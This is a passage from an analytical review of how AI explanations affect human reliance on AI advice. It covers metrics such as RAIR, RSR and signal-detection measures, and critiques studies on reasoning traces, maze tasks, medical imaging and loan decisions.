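Asking people how predictable they find a system is easier, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire for this. But Ana might well have called the bank predictable after reading its letter, even though she would have been wrong about Dora.

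Prediction is also not enough for the loan officer, who could learn to predict every score without knowing which ones are mistakes. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an argument by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that tests of a user's mental model do not reliably show how much an explanation will help the user and the system perform together.

### Telling right advice from wrong

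The most direct measures for an advised user are how often she follows correct advice and how often she repairs wrong advice.

Agreement with correct advice = correct advice the user follows ÷ all correct advice

Error recovery = wrong advice the user replaces with the correct answer ÷ all wrong advice

A user who agrees with an AI's advice may have reached the same answer without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have people decide before and after seeing the advice. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differed and one of them was right.

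Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ all cases where her first answer was wrong and the advice was correct

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept a correct answer despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where her first answer was correct and the advice was wrong

Both range from 0 to 1, and a user who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also gives formulas for two simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that neither measure shows whether reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

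Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them participants made a first decision before receiving the AI's advice. This design may lead people to defend the answer they have already committed to, and it doesn't match how many people use AI at work, where they never write down an answer first.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to separate *discrimination*, which is how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, from *response bias*, which is how readily they accept advice whatever its quality. Both are calculated from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Among cases where people initially disagreed with the advice, H is the share of correct advice they accept, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. When there are only two possible answers, H equals RAIR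 and F equals 1 − RSR.

Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, d′ is 0. The value of c is negative when people tend to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it.

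Suppose a researcher gives the loan officer 100 old applications, and the system's advice is right on 80 of them. Before seeing the advice, the officer is right on 60 of those 80 and on 12 of the other 20. She and the system therefore disagree on 32 applications. Given the advice alone, she switches to the system's answer in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. One kind of explanation makes her switch in three quarters of them, again regardless of who is right. Another makes her switch in 15 of the 20 disagreements where the system is right, but in only 3 of the 12 where it is wrong.

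| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Error recovery | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| RAIR | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| RSR | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| d′ | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| c | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 76 | 78 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation does not help the officer tell good advice from bad, and it halves her error recovery. But she makes two more correct decisions because the system is right more often than she is. The explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy or only agreement with correct advice. Berger and colleagues' model also implies that when a system is more accurate than its users, accepting more of its advice can improve decisions even if the users are poor at telling good advice from bad.

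The split also changes how some published results look. Buijsman's example of people who ignored good advice about fake hotel reviews comes from Schemmer and colleagues. Their system was 86% accurate overall, but they chose 16 reviews on which it was right only half the time, so ignoring it led to fewer mistakes than the 86% suggests. People who saw the advice alone had an RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%, meaning they switched to the system's answer in 30% of cases when it was right, compared with 28% when it was wrong. Both rates are low, so these people were reluctant to change their minds, and the resulting d′ of about 0.04 means they could hardly tell good advice from bad.

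For a second group, LIME also highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. Their RAIR was 39%, a borderline statistically significant difference from the first group's, and their RSR was 69%, which was not significantly different. The d′ calculated from these averages is about 0.23, higher than the first group's but still low.

Looking at only one of the two reliance measures can hide a decline in the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw similar examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature attributions, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice in general.

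Adding the two kinds of success together can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading its overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

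### Confidence that matches accuracy

A user also needs to know how sure to be of her decision so she can tell when to ask a colleague or look for more evidence. If she states her confidence as a percentage, a researcher can compare it with how often she has been right.

Overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of decisions that were correct

If the officer says she is 90% sure of each of ten decisions and gets six right, her overconfidence is 30 percentage points. Because overconfidence is an average, an officer who says she is 76% sure of each of 100 decisions and gets 76 right has an overconfidence of zero, even though we can't tell from her confidence which 24 decisions are wrong.

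The missing quality is *metacognitive sensitivity*, the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision came with more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A result of 50% means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 100% means that every correct decision came with more confidence than every incorrect one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies the idea to an AI system's reported confidence, and shows that a less accurate system can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The same reasoning applies to the officer if someone else has to decide which of her files to check.

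Many experiments record confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings can show sensitivity, but they can't directly show overconfidence, because the scale doesn't specify how often a person who answers "5" should be right.

### Using what the explanation taught

An explanation might help people only while it is on the screen. To find out whether they have learned anything they can use, a researcher has to take the explanation away and give them a task.

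Shymanski and colleagues did this with a decision few people understand well, namely when to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. They divided 189 people into three equal groups. Everyone chose claiming ages for ten fictional people or couples and then saw the best answers. One group received no explanations, and another received useful ones, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. The third received *placebic* explanations, which sound like explanations but add nothing, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." All three groups then did ten more cases without help.

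On the second set, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The useful explanations were clearly better than the placebic ones, but their advantage over no explanation was less certain. The difference in years was not statistically significant, though people who had received useful explanations did earn a significantly larger accuracy bonus than the group without explanations.

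This test suits explanations meant to teach. The participants learned how a pension scheme works but, unlike Ana, did not have to change anything in their own lives to benefit from it.

### Trust, satisfaction and the feeling of control

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation helped them, and many studies do. In the pension experiment, people were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. Other ratings were more informative. People who thought the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who thought the explanations had helped them understand (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their errors and bonuses, so they may have been reporting how well they had done rather than what the explanations had taught them.

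Shymanski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people who saw explanations of individual outputs overestimated how well they understood the system. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding after being tested on it, so a researcher who skipped the test would have recorded only the inflated ratings.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Schemmer and colleagues note that you might distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is your best option. In their experiment, the highlighted words changed how often people adopted correct advice, but average trust barely moved, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Sun found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so self-reported reliance accounts for only about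 18% of the variation in actual reliance. Even a perfect correlation would not show that people followed the right recommendations. In Sun's study, people reported relying on the system less when they used the underlying evidence and more when they used its explanations.

Similar findings come from quite different tasks. *Perceived System Predictability* reviews work in which a system's perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust in it but only modestly with accuracy. Cohen, Feng and Bloch found that trust, confidence and perceived clarity poorly predicted how well people and AI perform together.

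People can reasonably trust a system more than themselves if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings gave an average trust rating of 8.8 to a system that explained its output and 7.3 to one that didn't, and rated their confidence in their own scoring at 8.4. The paper concludes from these ratings and the participants' comments that their trust was misplaced. That may be right, but only a comparison with the correct answers can show whether the system made fewer mistakes than they did.

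Feeling autonomous is different from being autonomous, at least if autonomy means control over one's life, as Vaassen uses the word. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people gave higher ratings for trust and understanding when they could explore counterfactuals interactively, and it credits such explanations with fostering user agency. Those ratings don't show that anyone could do more than before. Ana might enjoy moving sliders for her income and her time in her job, and feel more in charge, even though the bank's formula ignores how long she has been employed. Conversely, a student who learns that GOV-1 strongly favours a degree she can't afford will probably feel less free, even though she can now plan better.

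### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the kinds of explanation that people get from chatbots. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not check the answer by solving the problem themselves. So they recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes.

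Each person saw eight problems with answers by DeepSeek R1, a language model that shows its raw reasoning trace. The researchers chose the problems so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

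The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the problem and the answer, and the second also saw the full reasoning trace. The third saw a summary of the trace written by another model, similar to the summaries commercial chatbots provide. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation from a model that had been asked to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

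The paper's main measure is *false trust*:

False trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

This differs from the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which is the false alarm rate. The paper's precision and recall figures make it possible to calculate one from the other. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. For every right answer they accepted, people accepted 1/precision − 1 wrong ones. Since half the answers were right, this gives:

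Share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1/precision − 1)

For the trace group, this is 0.760 × (1/0.579 − 1), or about 55%. It is 53% for the answer alone, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 47% for the two-sided one. The shares reported directly in the paper differ slightly, apparently because the precision and recall figures leave out a few responses. The table below uses the directly reported shares, and d′ and c are calculated from its first two columns with the formulas given earlier. They cover all answers, not only disagreements, because most participants did not first give an answer of their own.

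| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

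Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures for traces don't show this. People who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. They were more willing to accept answers, as the lower c shows, but also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The description fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though by 4 points compared with 14 for right ones.

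Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But by their own definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. The answer-only group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong, while the trace group accepted 129, of which 54 were wrong. The trace group therefore accepted slightly more wrong answers, but these were a smaller share of all the answers it accepted.

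False trust also depends on how often the system is right. If trace readers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates but 90% of the answers were right, their false trust would fall from 42% to about 7%, although they would be no better at spotting errors. We can therefore compare false trust between two studies only if their systems were wrong equally often. Hit and false alarm rates do not depend on the system's accuracy in this way, though people might well behave differently with a more reliable system.

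People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation. Both it and the summary led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though the summary's effects were weaker. Palod and colleagues, however, call the two-sided explanation the only format that did both. Overall, people judged 60.4% of the answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 60.5% with traces.

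The paper's statistical tests leave most of this unsettled. Each test compares a group with the two-sided group, so none tests whether traces differ from the answer alone. Two comparisons of people's judgments were statistically significant. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and the odds of a correct judgment were lower with the answer alone than with two-sided explanations (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the paper's twelve comparisons of this kind. Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often people accepted wrong or right answers.

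A rough calculation that treats each judgment as independent suggests that trace readers accepted about 2 to 28 percentage points more right answers than the answer-only group. For wrong answers, the difference could be anywhere from 14 points fewer to 14 points more. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that traces helped people recognise right answers. It gives no evidence that traces make people accept more wrong answers, but it can't rule this out. Both questions need a larger study.

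The results also varied with whether people thought they could solve the problem. Among those who said they could not, the group the experiment was designed for, people who read the trace did best, with 58.9% of judgments correct, compared with 56.7% for those given two-sided explanations and 46.7% for those given only the answer. Among those who thought they might be able to solve it with more time, people given two-sided explanations did best, with 64.0% correct. Each of these subgroups had few judgments, so the rankings may be due to chance.

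The clearest result is that people gave the best ratings to the type of explanation with which they accepted the most wrong answers. After each judgment, they said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of traces, although DeepSeek R1 had produced the traces on the way to its answers and another model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. They gave the rating after judging the answer, however, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was correct.

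The experiment did not measure error recovery. Participants could reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one, and most of them probably could not have supplied it. Rejecting a wrong answer is still useful if the user can ask somebody else.

### Different tests for the officer and for Ana

For an advised user such as the loan officer, the best measures are RAIR and RSR, or the d′ and c calculated from them. Researchers should report both discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), because the bank could get its officers to accept more advice without making them better judges of it. Error recovery also matters, particularly when there are more than two possible answers. The error rate in the test cases should be close to the system's error rate in practice, or researchers should at least report it, because people who see errors often may become more suspicious than they would be at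 work.

These measures don't apply to Ana, who can't override the bank. Her prediction score is more useful, especially if the new cases are altered versions of her own application, because she needs to know how the bank would respond to changes in her life in order to plan. A researcher can also ask applicants to choose a change they could really make, then apply the formula to the changed application.

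Planning success = applicants whose chosen change would get them the loan ÷ applicants who chose a change

For Ana, waiting for her credit lines to age would count as a success and closing one as a failure. The researcher would again need a group without explanations, because some people would choose well by luck.

Signal detection can still help measure whether people can contest mistakes. Suppose a researcher puts an error, such as another customer's missed payment, into half of a set of credit files and asks the applicants whether they would appeal. A good explanation should lead people to appeal more often when a refusal is based on an error than when it isn't. An explanation that merely made everyone angry would raise both appeal rates, and one like the letter about the liquidity profile would lower both.

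Vredenburgh's third ability, representing one's interests to the people who make the rules, is harder to measure. A researcher could check whether Ana's complaint concerns a rule the bank actually has, but Ana and the bank disagree about whether the complaint is a good one.

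## Do explanations help people decide better?

People usually decide better with an AI system's advice than without it, but adding an explanation often makes no measurable difference. Explanations sometimes help people catch the system's mistakes and sometimes make those mistakes more convincing. Researchers have to compare the same advice with and without an explanation to find out what the explanation adds. Many researchers instead test whether a person with an AI system does better than either would alone, which is a harder test to pass and reveals little about the explanation.

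### The earlier record

Early experiments often used AI systems that were far more accurate than the participants. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite, for example, a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Participants were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's advice and explanations. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so participants would have scored higher by simply agreeing with it more often.

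Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by a person.

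On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and 88% when highlights explaining the AI's answer were added. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, by contrast, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy.

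Explanations may also fail to protect doctors from biased AI advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and biased advice lowered this by 11.3 points. Heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them, and the difference was not significant. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 with them.

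*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), a reanalysis of the same studies, reports that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), the combination tends to do worse than AI alone on decision tasks but tends to help on creative tasks. These findings don't show that explanations are useless, because a doctor who does worse than the AI when its advice is explained might do even worse without the explanation.

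### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. They gave 27 master's students puzzles in which a grid of shapes is missing one panel and the solver chooses the right panel from eight options. Each student answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that most affected the answer of DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles.

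The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The rise in confidence was statistically significant, but the small drop in accuracy was not.

The explanations did not help the students recognise the AI's mistakes either. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. But a modest benefit could easily go undetected in a study of 27 people. The study also had no group that took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle for longer.

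The students did respond to their own confidence. When the AI disagreed with them, those who had given their first answer the lowest confidence rating switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had given the highest. This makes sense if people are more often right when they feel sure, but it doesn't take into account how good the AI's answer is.

Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five equal groups and gave each student ten hard puzzles. One group worked without AI and was right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a language-model explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. They were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, and the differences among them were not significant. The advice more than doubled the students' accuracy, but the AI was right on six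 of the ten puzzles, so even the best group did hardly better than it would have by accepting every answer.

The groups seemed to differ more in error recovery, which was 16.2% with language-model explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. Each group had 20 students with four wrong answers each, so students corrected 13 of 80 mistakes in the first group and 30 of 80 in the second. A test across all four groups with AI fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

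The comparison is also flawed because Claude supplied the answers that came with explanations, while DCNet supplied those that came with probabilities. The researchers selected puzzles separately for each group so that each AI would be right on six and wrong on four. The students who saw probabilities may simply have faced mistakes that were easier to spot.

In a third study, which used LSAT questions, language-model explanations did best. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions each, with ChatGPT-5 answers that were again right six times out of ten. The table shows the results alongside those of the two puzzle groups. The 57.0% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

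| | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

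Students who saw language-model explanations of the LSAT answers were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. They accepted more of the AI's correct advice and corrected more of its mistakes, so the explanations appear to have informed as well as persuaded them. Even so, they left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

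The difference between the groups in error recovery is less certain, because the paper gives the same test result for it as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. A rough calculation suggests that the gap between 47.5% and 27.5% is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.01), but it treats every answer as independent and does not correct for comparing several groups.

The paper's first version had the phrase "Persuasion Paradox" in its title, but the revised version dropped it. The phrase fits the puzzle studies much better than the LSAT study. Students' ratings also varied in how misleading they were. In the staged study, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. But in each of the two later studies, the kind of support that students rated clearest also had the highest accuracy.

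Cohen and colleagues consider it possible that explanations work for verbal problems and fail for visual ones, since an explanation in words is easier to apply to an argument than to an arrangement of shapes. But they acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause, because the studies also used different AI models and different explanations.

Whether an explanation covers every option may matter a lot. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to give the logic behind the option it thought best, but for the LSAT they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option and how it related to the question. A student could compare the comments and notice if the AI's choice had a weak case. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment gave readers a similar opportunity. The expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study may have been less useful for this because Bansal's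 team had written an argument for each option, including the wrong ones.

DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, which could show a student that the answer was uncertain. ChatGPT-5 gave less warning because it often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the decisions of students who saw DCNet's probabilities would have been if the AI's answer had replaced the student's whenever its most probable option led the next by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the students' actual 60.5%. This rule improves accuracy by letting the AI make many of the decisions, so it doesn't help people who want to make their own.

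### Explanations that are cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that the results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. A *checkable explanation* is one whose claims the reader can easily test against evidence at hand.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI system's only output is that the maze has a way out, you must either trust it or solve the maze yourself. If it also draws the route, you can check whether the route crosses a wall. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take a very long time to find but are quick to check. However, a route that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, because the maze might still have another way out.

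Most explanations in XAI research don't let people verify the system's answer. If a system highlights the words that made it call a review negative, the reader learns what influenced the system but still has to judge the review. But if a system answers a factual question and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that contains the answer, the reader can see that the answer is correct.

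Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. In all five cases where they did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with AI also outperformed both when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known. As they say themselves, whether an explanation allows verification is often a matter of degree, so knowing the results could have influenced how they classified the doubtful cases.

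Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that *overreliance*, following the system when it is wrong, is avoidable because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a correct answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

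Across five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route it gave went through a wall.

In the first study, drawing the route on the maze reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. It made no detectable difference in 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in 25-by-25 mazes. The second study replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and people who received them relied on wrong answers about as much as people who saw no explanation.

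Making the mistakes more obvious helped further. When the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up more for a drawn route than for written directions, and more in a medium maze than in an easy one.

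These experiments are good evidence that the effort needed to check advice can affect reliance, because the researchers varied the effort and left the advice the same. But the mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model can give a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and someone who wants to mislead can ask it for one. The stakes were also low, and Vasconcelos and colleagues don't know whether their results would hold for decisions about people's freedom or health.

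The loan officer may be able to check part of an explanation. If the explanation is that a missed payment lowered Ana's score, the officer can check the payment records and may find that the payment belonged to someone else. But the officer cannot tell from the file whether Ana will repay the loan. Fok and Weld point out that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. In such cases, an explanation can reveal a faulty input without establishing whether the advice is right.

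Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to how well people decide. This makes sense for the maze, since a route that avoids every wall leads out even if the AI found the exit another way. They limit their argument to people who decide with AI advice, so it does not cover Ana, who needs to know what the bank actually counted.

### What the cost of checking leaves unexplained

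The effort of checking an explanation doesn't clearly predict Cohen and colleagues' results. Explanations helped with the LSAT and not with the visual puzzles, even though the puzzle explanations seem quicker to check. Students could test a claim that each row adds one triangle by looking at the rows, while testing a comment on an LSAT argument meant going back to the argument and thinking about it. The theory could still be right if matching words to shapes is harder than it looks, but the studies did not measure how much effort checking took or how often the students did it.

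Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help people judge reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study because the reviews were too easy to judge without them, and didn't help with LSAT questions because the explanations were too complicated. Participants' reports give this some support, since about 17% of those who judged reviews described using the explanations to check the AI, compared with only 2% of those who answered LSAT questions. But if an easy task can account for one failure and a complicated explanation for another, the theory will fit almost any result unless researchers measure both kinds of difficulty beforehand. One way to measure them is to ask how much pay people would give up for an explanation.

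The results for beer and book reviews are harder to reconcile with the theory. The task and the type of explanation were the same, so checking the AI's answer should have taken about as much effort in both cases. But explaining the answer made people worse at handling the AI's mistakes on beer reviews and better at handling them on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the mistakes on book reviews were more obvious, but that has to do with what people already knew, which an explanation does not change.

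People can also learn over time when to trust a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* compares studies that told participants whether their decisions had been correct with studies that did not. People working with AI tended to outperform either the person or the AI alone when they received both explanations and feedback, but tended to do worse when they received explanations without feedback. Someone who learns that a system's last few confident explanations were wrong has a reason to doubt the next one, even if she cannot check it.

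This comparison has an important weakness, since the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways from those without. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants received feedback after every answer, and people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations. The experiment fits the pattern in the reanalysis even though explanations did not measurably improve performance. Researchers would have to vary feedback and explanations separately to find out whether each makes the other more useful.

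### Clinicians reading scans

Medical images offer a more realistic test of checkable explanations, because a mark on a scan shows a doctor where to look. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 clinicians to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each clinician read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Annotations made clinicians less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

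*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participants included 50 radiologists and 75 other doctors or trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as without AI, so a clinician who would be right on 75% of scans alone would be right on about 85% with that advice. The annotations did not significantly reduce reading time, perhaps because clinicians took the time to check them.

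Because that odds ratio compares annotated advice with no advice, it does not isolate the effect of the annotations. It also covers only cases in which the AI was right, so it can't show whether the annotations made clinicians accept more wrong advice.

Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This depends partly on how often the AI is right. If the AI makes 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a clinician who rejects 15% of the correct advice makes six mistakes, while one who follows half of the wrong advice makes five. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), a study of over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found that ignoring good advice was the more common and more harmful problem. In such settings, even a merely persuasive explanation could improve diagnoses on average, just as it improved the loan officer's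 decisions.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) reports a more direct comparison, an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of diseased scans and the share of healthy scans classified correctly) was 79.1% for those given unexplained AI predictions and 83.8% for those given explained ones. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the benefit seems to have come from fewer false alarms. The explanations may have let radiologists check suspicious spots and see that they were harmless.

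HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which other clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. Seeing an explanation before forming their own view also made people rely more on the AI. How useful an explanation of an image is to an expert probably depends on whether it points to something she can recognise as a sign of disease, and on whether she examines it critically or takes it as confirmation.

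### Feeling less in charge

Explanations might also affect how much people feel that a decision is their own. Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, gave 557 students, mostly in business, ten scenarios about matters such as hiring and budgeting. All saw the same AI recommendations. Half received only a brief statement, while the other half also received six to eight bullet points of reasons. After each scenario, the students rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I would feel this decision is MY decision" and "This decision reflects my values".

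The students who saw detailed reasons gave an average autonomy rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the others. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.19). Margondai and colleagues call the effect robust, but they report separate results for only six of the ten scenarios, and the difference was significant in two of those. When they asked about autonomy again at the end, the two groups' average ratings were almost identical, at 3.38 and 3.37.

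They also argue that the effect depends on personality, so rules requiring transparency for everyone may harm some people. The evidence for this is weak. Students who scored high on openness to experience felt 0.06 points more autonomous with detailed reasons. With 182 students in that comparison, a difference that small could easily be chance. The effect also disappeared among students aged 23 to 25 and reappeared among the 35 students older than 25, which is hard to explain by growing experience.

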